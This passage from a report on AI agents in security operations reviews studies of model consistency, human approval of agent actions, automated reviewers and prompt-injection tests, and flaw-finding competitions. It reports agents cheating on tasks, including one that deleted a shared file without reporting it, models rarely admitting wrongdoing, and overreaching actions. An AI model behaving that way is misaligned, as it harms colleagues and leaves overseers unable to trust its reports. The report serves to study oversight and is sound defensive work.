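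Models from different companies also tended to fail the same questions. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. This weakens the case for using a second model to check the first. Two models that each miss 5 percent of attacks would both miss only 0.25 percent if their errors were independent, but overlapping errors could bring that figure much closer to 5 percent.

Consistency seems to be improving faster than Rabanser and colleagues found. Claude Fable 5.1 got all sixteen answers right for 49.7 percent of the groups, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so for 73.7 percent. The exam consists of single questions answered without tools, so a model that is consistent on it may still vary over a long investigation. The exam is also harder than everyday use in one respect, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Most errors involved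 images. On text, which makes up most of a security log, the nine best models got all sixteen right for 83 to 97 percent of the groups.

An agent can also consistently do the wrong thing. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating here means finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without doing the job properly, or crossing a boundary along the way. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. In a SOC, the equivalent might be an agent that clears a backlog by closing alerts it hasn't investigated.

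The test has 25 scenarios, each run repeatedly. Gray Swan publishes a cheating rate of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A Ukrainian report from InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), adds figures for other models, including 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7. The table lists some of these rates alongside results from Humanity's First Exam.

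| Model | Right on a single try | All sixteen answers right | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 8.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% | 62.8% |

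A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how often it cheats (last column). Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Claude Opus 5.5 scored within two points of each other on a single try, but Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than four times as often. Gemini 4 Neon was much more consistent than Opus 5.5 but cheated about twice as often. An operator choosing a model therefore has to check its cheating rate as well as its accuracy and consistency.

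An average can also be low when cheating is concentrated in one scenario. An agent that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would have an average cheating rate of 0.8 percent. If that scenario resembled a SOC's daily work, the operator should expect a rate nearer 20 percent.

Cheating rates also depend on the task and on what counts as cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute counts any step outside a test's permitted scope or against its explicit rules. It treats its figures as minimums because the model it uses to detect cheating can miss some cases. All five leading models cheated at least once in its security tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When testers later asked the models about what they had done, the models said it was wrong less than half the time. A SOC should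 therefore check the tool logs, instead of asking the agent, to find out whether it kept to the rules.

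## What experiments with analysts and approvers found

An operator who keeps a person in charge of an agent's decisions expects that person to notice when the agent is wrong. In the expected-loss rule for removing approval, r is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer would stop, and the worked examples assumed it was 80 percent. Three controlled studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how many planted mistakes people caught. Microsoft ran one with security analysts, Anthropic ran another with paid software testers, and an independent researcher ran the third with people who had no software background. In all three, people who could see the agent's verdict or request stopped fewer than 80 percent of the mistakes.

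### Microsoft's trial of its phishing agent

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, reports how 167 outside security analysts worked with and without Microsoft's phishing agent. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported, using screenshots, the text of the message and images of the pages its links opened. Microsoft assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

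- 52 saw the emails in random order with no mention of AI (the control group).
- 56 saw the agent's verdict and explanation for each email, and received the ones it called malicious first.
- 59 received the emails in that same order without learning that an agent had arranged them.

The agent had correctly judged all 93 emails in the pool, 11 of which were malicious, so Bono created mistakes by reversing some verdicts and attaching explanations that fitted the emails. Each queue contained 23 correct verdicts, one attack marked "not malicious" and one harmless email marked "malicious", which gave the agent 80 percent precision and 80 percent recall. Analysts in the second group also saw its accuracy, which was 80 percent for "malicious" verdicts and 95 percent for "not malicious" ones. Those who worked in good faith earned between $35 and $85, depending on speed and accuracy, and a correct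 answer on an attack counted four times as much as one on a harmless email.

The table shows how often analysts were wrong. The control group judged the same kinds of email without seeing any verdict.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong, verdict shown | Wrong, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious (correct) | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Not malicious (correct) | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |
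| Attack | Not malicious (planted error) | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, the analysts who saw that verdict had an error rate about 6 percentage points higher than the control group's, a difference well within chance. They also spent 53 percent longer on each malicious email, about 2.8 minutes against 1.9. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they match its totals only as minutes.) Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. The evidence is thin, because each analyst saw only one planted false alarm. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference in error rates runs from 13 points lower to 25 points higher.

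The last row shows a much clearer difference. Analysts who saw a "not malicious" verdict on a real attack missed it 46 percent of the time, against 17 percent for those who saw no verdict. That is a difference of 29 points, with a similar rough interval of about 12 to 46 points. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict with less checking than it needs.

### Where the headline gains come from

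In Bono's best-known results, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute and had a 77 percent higher F1 score (0.93 against 0.53). Both figures are for the arrangement Microsoft sells, in which the agent closes the emails it judges harmless and analysts see only the rest. Nobody in the trial worked that way, so Bono calculated them by combining the analysts' performance on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the others.

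Bono attributes 83 percent of the gain in speed to the shorter queue and 17 percent to the agent's verdicts and explanations. Because 12 percent of the emails were malicious, the control group had to read more than eight emails for each attack, while analysts with a perfect agent would read only attacks. When analysts judged the whole queue, those with the agent took 50.5 minutes and the control group took 56.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

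The headline figures also assume that the agent makes no mistakes, as it did on these 93 emails. Eleven attacks without a miss are weak evidence, since an agent that missed 24 percent of attacks would still have a 5 percent chance of catching all eleven. Bono also calculated the gains for an agent with 80 percent precision and recall, which the paper says is close to Microsoft's own measurements on large random samples. That makes the lower figures more realistic:

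| Assumed agent | Attacks found per minute, relative to control | Analysts' precision | Analysts' recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent (control group) | 1 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Perfect | 6.5 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 80% precision and recall | 5.0 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

If 20 percent of emails were malicious instead of 12 percent, the imperfect agent's speedup would fall to 3.1 times. The drop in recall from 0.79 to 0.70 is not statistically significant once Bono adjusts for the analysts' experience.

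An F1 of 0.77 is a large improvement on 0.53, but the agent alone would have scored 0.80. Of every 100 emails the agent labeled malicious, 80 would be attacks and 20 would be harmless. At the error rates in the trial, analysts would correctly reject about 9 of the 20 false alarms, but they would also reject about 10 of the 80 real attacks. Requiring an analyst's agreement before locking an account would therefore prevent about as many correct locks as mistaken ones. Analysts in a working SOC would probably do better, because they could search the login records or call the employee.

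In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), analysts using an investigation product from the vendor Dropzone were also faster (by 45 to 61 percent) and more accurate (by 22 to 29 percent). Averages like these do not measure what analysts do when the AI is wrong, so Bono's planted errors are more useful for deciding who should review what.

### Should people review the emails an agent clears?

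Bono argues against showing analysts emails that have received a "not malicious" verdict. Analysts tend to agree with that verdict whether it is right or wrong, so showing them these emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection.

The same results also support the opposite reading, because analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught 54 percent of the attacks that the agent had supposedly missed. If an agent has 80 percent recall and people review only the emails it flags, they confirm 88 percent of the attacks it flagged, so overall recall is 70 percent. Reviewing the cleared emails as well would add 11 points (0.2 × 0.54) and bring recall to 81 percent, about what the control group managed with no agent.

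Whether analysts should spend time checking the emails an agent clears depends on the agent's recall and the cost of a missed attack. If 120 of 1,000 reported emails are malicious, an agent with 80 percent precision and recall clears 880 emails, including 24 attacks. At 1.8 minutes per email, analysts would need about 26 hours to check all 880 and would catch 13 attacks, or one for every two hours of work. They would also raise about 120 false alarms. Two hours is little time to spend if a missed attack costs $100,000, as in the earlier example. If the agent had 99 percent recall, catching each attack would take about 40 hours, and Bono's conclusion would be much easier to accept.

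A third option is for analysts to review cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdict. The control group missed only 17 percent of attacks, so analysts might catch 20 of the 24 this way instead of 13. They would also raise about 300 false alarms, so blind review is too much work for the whole queue but reasonable for a random sample. A blind sample would also give the operator a fairer estimate of how many attacks the agent misses. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes an AI assistant in a working SOC, explains that the analysts who used the assistant could not judge its accuracy independently because its reasoning had influenced them.

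Agreeing with the agent was a sensible strategy in the trial. On average, seeing the agent's correct "not malicious" verdicts led an analyst to raise about four fewer false alarms per queue, while seeing its one wrong "not malicious" verdict led to 0.29 more missed attacks. Under the trial's scoring, that was a net gain of almost three points. Agreeing would be a mistake in a SOC where one missed attack does more harm than fourteen false alarms.

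Outside the trial, reviewers may miss more than 46 percent of the attacks that the agent misses, for two reasons. The planted errors were attacks that the agent had recognised, and the ones it really misses may be harder for people to spot too. Also, one in twenty of the emails with a "not malicious" verdict was an attack, which is more than most queues of cleared alerts would contain.

Radiologists show a similar effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers examined scans with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without the prompts to 39 percent with them. The sample was small and contained unusually many AI errors, but the 32-point drop is close to the 29 points in Microsoft's trial.

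### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic studied people approving actions, whereas Bono studied people judging emails. Anthropic ran its test before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect, and the vendor recorded each tester's answer.

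The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, in which a separate model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
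|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the automated reviewer could stop a command, the two together would have blocked 943, or 89.6 percent. That is 0.6 points more than the reviewer alone and 76 points more than the person alone.

People also caught only 5 percent of the commands that auto mode let through, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. If people's mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of 6. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

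The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, a decline usually called approval fatigue. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, so part of the decline could reflect differences between testers who saw few prompts and those who saw many.

The setting probably made people perform worse than they would at their own work. The testers had no project to protect, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Anthropic also chose the commands and sells the product that did better. But the evidence on false alarms favours auto mode, which in an earlier test blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees.

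### How often auto mode itself is wrong

Auto mode's miss rate depends heavily on the test. The early figure of 17 percent comes from only 52 real actions that went too far, so the true rate for such actions could be from about 9 to 30 percent. The same version missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. Apollo Research, an AI safety company in the UK, later tested the reviewer on artificial examples designed to expose its weaknesses. The reviewer missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it.

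In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a miss rate of 81 percent on tasks they deliberately made ambiguous. They attribute the gap to the different workload.

The 52 real actions are some evidence that human review can work. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so people doing their own work had stopped at least some of them. The sample doesn't measure what share of all dangerous actions people stop. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

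Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 percent even without auto mode or any other added safeguard, so the test is very weak evidence of how much the reviewer contributes. Attempts against OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19 percent of the time with full access and 5.8 percent with Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated.

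In August 2026, the software developer Simon Willison accepted that people who must constantly click "OK" will not keep an agent safe. He pointed out that auto mode still allowed 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results.

### Rules written in advance

If people approve an agent's requests too readily, they might do better by setting rules before it starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Yan had no sponsor, recruited the participants online and paid them $10 each.

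Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. It proposed 18 actions: 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them. These 7 included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions and permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group decided on every action. A second decided only on 10 actions that a model had selected, which included all 7 that went beyond the tasks. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

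| | Decided on every action | Model chose what to ask | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions among the prompts | 7 | 7 | 5.7 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided case by case, with a 95 percent interval from 8 to 32 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all the necessary actions.

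The rules had little effect because most of them only required the assistant to ask for approval. Of the 140 rules the 35 participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead. Participants had approved 133 of them when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

This group approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent in the group that decided on everything. Part of the gap is due to selection, because people who had chosen "never" no longer saw those prompts, leaving more permissive people to answer them. But more overreach also went ahead in the group as a whole, so selection can't explain the entire gap. Yan's data don't establish what caused the rest. People who had written rules may have felt better protected, but their ratings of how much control they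 had did not differ reliably from those of the other groups.

The clearest missed opportunity was in the rule for private information. Both actions involving it were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping any necessary work. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". They could not know what would come up that day, and "ask" must have seemed the cautious answer. A SOC is in a better position because it knows the agent's job in advance and can rule out whatever that job never requires.

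Yan's study also has limits. It took participants about 11 minutes on average and involved no real accounts. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended, although the gap was larger, at 25 points, among the participants originally randomised. The study also counted any action the task did not require as "overreach", including calling the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Of the people who decided case by case, 88 percent allowed that call. They blocked the other six overreaching actions 68 percent of the time.

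### Why the two studies of approval disagree

Yan's participants stopped 60 percent of overreaching actions when they decided case by case, while Anthropic's testers stopped 14 percent of dangerous commands. The gap seems surprising because the testers, unlike Yan's participants, were professionals, and the commands they reviewed were more obviously harmful.

One likely reason is that dangerous prompts were rarer for the testers, who saw only one, in some cases after 50 or more ordinary prompts, whereas 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day were overreach. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in images of baggage. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to say that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other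 objects did not reliably change. In some experiments, rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent.

The effect also occurs with email. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, had people handle 300 messages in a simulated office job. Attacks succeeded significantly more often when they made up 1 percent of the messages than 5 or 20 percent. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because automation that filters out most attacks makes people worse at catching the rest.

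Yan's participants also read plain descriptions, such as "Read your private messages", whereas coding agents often show the command itself, which can hide its effect even from an expert. For example, a user who approves an ordinary-looking setup script approves whatever it contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them.

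The two groups also had different reasons to care. Neither study put real data at risk, but Yan asked participants to imagine that the bank account, messages and money were their own, while Anthropic's testers worked in an environment that belonged to the study. Yan also told participants that their job was to supervise the assistant. Anthropic's testers had coding to do and probably saw the prompts as interruptions.

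Fatigue within a session can account for only a small part of the gap. Even early on, the testers blocked just 17 percent of dangerous commands, more than 40 points below Yan's figure. Neither study varied rarity, wording or ownership separately, so how much each matters is unknown. The two results are best read as measurements of approval under very different conditions. A SOC that sends its analysts a long series of cryptic prompts will probably get a result closer to Anthropic's.

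### What an operator may infer about security analysts

Only Bono studied security analysts, and they judged emails rather than approving actions. None of the controlled studies covered here measured how often an analyst would stop an agent from locking the wrong account or disconnecting the wrong server.

Expertise probably helps people resist wrong AI advice, but the evidence is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no automation bias in studies where experts did tasks that matched their jobs, and more in studies that paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. The West Point group had about 60 percent lower odds of following wrong AI advice on easy items.

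Experience did not remove the problem in medicine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how rarity affected them. Working where mistakes are dangerous may not help much either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of developers who use coding agents. For six of seven types of action, those in safety-critical work reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers.

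An operator should therefore use a much lower value of r than 80 percent until local evidence supports a higher one. Bono's analysts rejected 46 percent of false "malicious" verdicts, which is the nearest available figure for an analyst deciding whether to lock an account. In the earlier example, requiring an analyst's approval before the agent disconnected the payment server cost $30 and, with r at 80 percent, prevented an expected loss of $400. Approval would still be worthwhile at 46 percent, where it would prevent an expected loss of $230, but not at 5 percent, the rate of Anthropic's testers late in their sessions, where it would prevent only $25.

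This is a reason to require approval only for a few important actions. If the same analyst also has to approve every log search, they may have stopped reading the prompts by the time the one about the payment server arrives. Refusing an action should also take no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work.

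An operator can't judge the quality of review from how busy or confident the reviewers are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that had introduced hidden defects. The reviewers ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, even though the share of defects they found varied widely. Likewise, the extra time Bono's analysts spent on malicious emails does not prove they were checking the right things.

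A SOC can measure r directly by copying Bono's method. It could add old attacks falsely labeled "harmless" and proposed locks on the wrong accounts to the review queue, then count how many the analysts catch. A simulated account system would keep approved locks from taking effect. About 100 planted cases of each kind would give an estimate accurate to within 10 percentage points. The SOC would have to space them out, since frequent mistakes are easier to catch than rare ones.

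Telling analysts the result of every case could make them worse. Caruso and colleagues found that immediate feedback on each decision strengthened people's tendency to miss rare targets, probably because they kept hearing that they had been right to report nothing. In earlier experiments the paper describes, short sessions with many targets and immediate feedback had the opposite effect, and people remained more willing to report a target when they returned to ordinary work. A SOC could try similar short practice sessions that include many of the agent's mistakes.

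## Trials in which the agent's result can be checked

The analysts in Microsoft's trial had to judge emails by reading them and could not confirm their answers from anything on their screens. Some security work is easier to check. If an agent reports that a certain file crashes a program, anyone can open the file in that program to see whether it does. Such a crash may reveal a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, and a developer can test a proposed patch by opening the file again. There is no such test for a dismissed alert, and a SOC seldom looks at it again.

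### From a crash to a judgement of intent

Even in work on software flaws, some claims are much easier to check than others. The table lists claims from easiest to hardest to check, and the last two come from a SOC.

| Claim | How someone checks it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This input crashes the program | Run it again | Whether an attacker could use the crash |
| This patch stops the crash | Rebuild the program, rerun the input and the project's tests | Anything the tests don't cover |
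| This patch is correct | A developer who knows the code reads it | Developers disagree |
| This flaw is serious | Developers consider how people use the software | The answer varies from one user to another |
| This alert is harmless | An analyst searches for signs of an attack | Attacks that left no trace in those logs |
| This employee meant to leak the file | An investigator asks, and weighs motives | Often the whole question |

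Disagreement between developers is a problem. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers (the people who look after an open-source project) reviewed code changes without merging them. The changes included 47 by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers would have accepted only 68 percent of these.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

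DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to see whether software could find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. The rules barred people from intervening, so the systems were limited instead by a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models per team, and bad patches could not reach the software's users. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the organisers' records.

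The organisers awarded points according to how much developer time a submission would save. A patch earned up to six points, an input that proved a flaw up to two, and a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report up to one. Teams lost points for false submissions, and a team that was right only 40 percent of the time on a task lost 13 percent of its score for that task. These deductions moved one team, Theori, from ahead of the security company Trail of Bits to behind it, in third place, where the prize was $1.5 million smaller than for second.

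According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). An operator would normally run only one system, and the winner, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, found 43 and received credit for patching 31, according to the team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025). The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, 12 of which the systems had patched.

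DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the agency's figure of about $152 per task is the cost per successful submission of any kind, including a verdict on a bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each planted flaw that at least one of them found. The cost per flaw is high partly because seven systems were looking for the same flaws, and it excludes the cost of two years of engineering.

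Under laboratory conditions, Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 flaws without a language model. They used fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of machine-made inputs and watches for crashes. But six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, which is better evidence of what the language models contributed than the total of 54.

Most of the gap between the teams' scores came from whether their systems kept running. Two of Atlantis's strongest rivals performed worse partway through, probably because one very large program filled their disks. Another team's system ran out of memory and never recovered. A SOC that leaves an agent alone overnight needs a separate alarm that goes off when the agent stops.

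### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

*PatchIsland* (2026) explains that the organisers checked the patches by hand after the competition, because a patch can stop a crash and pass the project's tests without being correct. Atlantis's own checks had accepted the patches it submitted for 42 flaws, but the organisers rejected the patches for 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues, who worked from the official database, give a lower error rate for Atlantis, 16 percent, and a rate of 21 percent for Trail of Bits.

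They also gave two simpler agents the planted flaws, along with the inputs that triggered them. For 53 flaws, Claude Code produced patches that passed every automatic check, but experts judged 20 of these patches (38 percent) wrong. The other agent's patches passed for 57 flaws, and experts judged 26 of them (46 percent) wrong. Some patches put an arbitrary limit on a loop that should have ended by itself. One stopped a crash but gave images the wrong colours along their edges.

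Those agents used a model from early 2025. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes steady progress since then, but some patches still pass all the automated checks without fixing the flaw, and the paper puts these in a separate category.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result. When models received partly wrong guidance, only 26 percent of their patches fixed the flaw without creating a new security problem or making a mistaken change to the program. CyberScoop reports that the test covered two models and six difficult flaws. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* criticizes the study with some justice, pointing out that the automated grader was wrong about one time in three and that there was no human baseline. The 26 percent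 is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI patches succeed in general. The critique also notes that human maintainers had released faulty fixes for two of the programs, which is a further reason not to treat a passed test as proof that a patch is correct, whoever wrote it.

### ARTEMIS and ten professional testers

The AI Cyber Challenge used copies of software. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, instead tested agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines while people were using it. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Ten professionals did the same job for $2,000 each, and the researchers compared up to ten hours of work from each participant. They also entered two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS.

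| | Findings submitted | Valid | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 (82%) | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 (55%) | $18 |
| Ten professionals, added together | 71 | 69 (97%) | about $60 |

The version with several models came second overall, ahead of nine of the professionals, on a score that gave more points for severe and technically difficult findings. The paper's abstract compares the agent's cost of $18 an hour with a professional's $60, but the $18 version came seventh, and nearly half its findings were false. The better version had only 11 findings, of which 82 percent were valid, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 48 to 98 percent.

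University staff and the researchers had to check every finding, so the false ones took up their time. In one case ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password, but the server had sent it back to the login page. The share of valid findings also does not measure what an agent misses. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that both versions of ARTEMIS missed because reaching it required using a graphical interface.

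The agents had a student-level account and permission to test twelve listed sections of the network. They were not allowed to damage data, disrupt services or try to deceive staff. A trained student watched each session live and could end it in three independent ways: by killing the agent's process, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. The university's IT staff, who knew about the test, also watched the network and approved suspicious actions that their defences would otherwise have blocked.

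No agent left its scope or did anything unsafe. That is reassuring about the agents under human supervision, but it is weak evidence about the agents themselves. Only five agent runs in the main comparison produced any findings. Even if agents broke the rules in 45 percent of such runs, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing no violations in five runs. The hourly costs also exclude the people who supervised the agents.

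### Flaw-finding programmes in 2026

By mid-2026 the large AI companies were using agents to find flaws on a far greater scale. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that two consecutive releases of the Chrome browser fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined. One flaw that Google's agents found had been in the code for over 13 years. Google does not say how many of the 1,072 its agents found, and outside researchers were also sending in far more reports than before.

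Google's agents read source code on locked-down machines without general internet access, and they may not change the local system or open files outside the source folders. Other software tries to reproduce each reported bug. Agents then draft fixes and tests, and a developer reviews the result. Google says that checking one report by hand used to take from 5 to 30 minutes or more. At 30 minutes each, the false reports in every 100 would waste about three hours if 6 were false, and more than twenty hours at the cheaper ARTEMIS version's error rate.

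Volunteer maintainers bear this burden when the reports come from outside. HackerOne's *Patch the Planet* notes that automation has made reports easier to file than to confirm. To try to correct this, an OpenAI programme in which HackerOne is a partner has engineers reproduce and re-rate every finding before a maintainer sees it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that frontier models "produce a high volume of false positives". Maintainers decide which patches to use. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the programme submitted 64 code changes to 19 projects in its first week. A public tally by Trail of Bits (2026) shows that maintainers had already merged 37 and the other 27 were still open.

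A merged patch is strong confirmation that a reported flaw is real, and so is independent discovery. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of October 2026 describes a critical flaw in PHP, a language that many websites run on. A partner firm found the flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the security company Wiz found it independently. PHP's maintainers led work on the fix.

By contrast, OpenAI's March 2026 *Codex Security* announcement reports 792 critical findings from 1.2 million code changes, but not how many of those findings humans confirmed. It also reports that false positives fell by more than half, but doesn't give the starting rate.

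Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. Its agents scan open-source code, and outside security firms try to reproduce what they find, reassess the severity and check whether a fix already exists. A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

- 37,966 candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw before any checking
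- 6,376 findings reviewed by outside firms, of which 6,009 (94.2 percent) were valid
- 5,087 findings reported to maintainers, including 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly and that may contain false positives
- 629 findings patched.

The 94.2 percent figure applies only to the one-sixth of the candidates that the firms have reviewed. The figure for the rest could be higher or lower, depending on how Anthropic chose which to send first.

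Maintainers also apply a stricter test than the reviewers do, since they judge whether a flaw matters in their project and not only whether it is real. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared maintainers' severity ratings with Claude's in Anthropic's public ledger that September. Claude rated 91.5 percent of the findings high or critical, and maintainers rated 51.3 percent of the same findings that way. The ledger also listed more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). Of five reports to the maintainers of curl, a widely used download tool, three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Garrity's employer sells vulnerability data, but anyone can repeat his counts from the ledger.

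Only 12 percent of the reported findings have a patch. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number suspicious and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. The number is low partly because maintainers are overloaded. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), some asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic has published a digital fingerprint of each finding in the ledger, so when the details come out, outsiders will be able to confirm that nobody has altered them since the fingerprint was published. This partly answers Schneier's objection, but only for findings the company eventually reveals.

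### From finding flaws to acting alone

These agents can be wrong often and still be worth running unattended, because a reliable check can catch their mistakes before they cause harm. Rerunning a crash exposes nearly every false crash report, so r in the expected-loss rule is close to 100 percent, and the check takes almost no effort. A false report that gets through wastes perhaps half an hour. The cheaper version of ARTEMIS was wrong about 45 percent of the time and still found six real weaknesses, though that error rate would be intolerable in an agent that locks accounts. The results support letting agents search and draft patches by themselves, but not release patches, because the automatic checks missed so many bad ones.

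Closing an alert is harder to justify on this evidence, because it depends on showing that something is absent. The AI Cyber Challenge tested this skill on a small scale by sending the systems 13 bug reports, of which 8 described real flaws and 5 did not. Systems that relied on reproducing the flaw could confirm a real report but could not reject a false one, because failing to trigger a flaw doesn't prove that it isn't there. Two systems that mainly let a language model judge the reports got 10 and 9 right, while accepting every report would have scored 8. Thirteen reports are too few to rank the methods, but systems that could find and patch flaws in unfamiliar code did little better than accepting every report on the task closest to triage.

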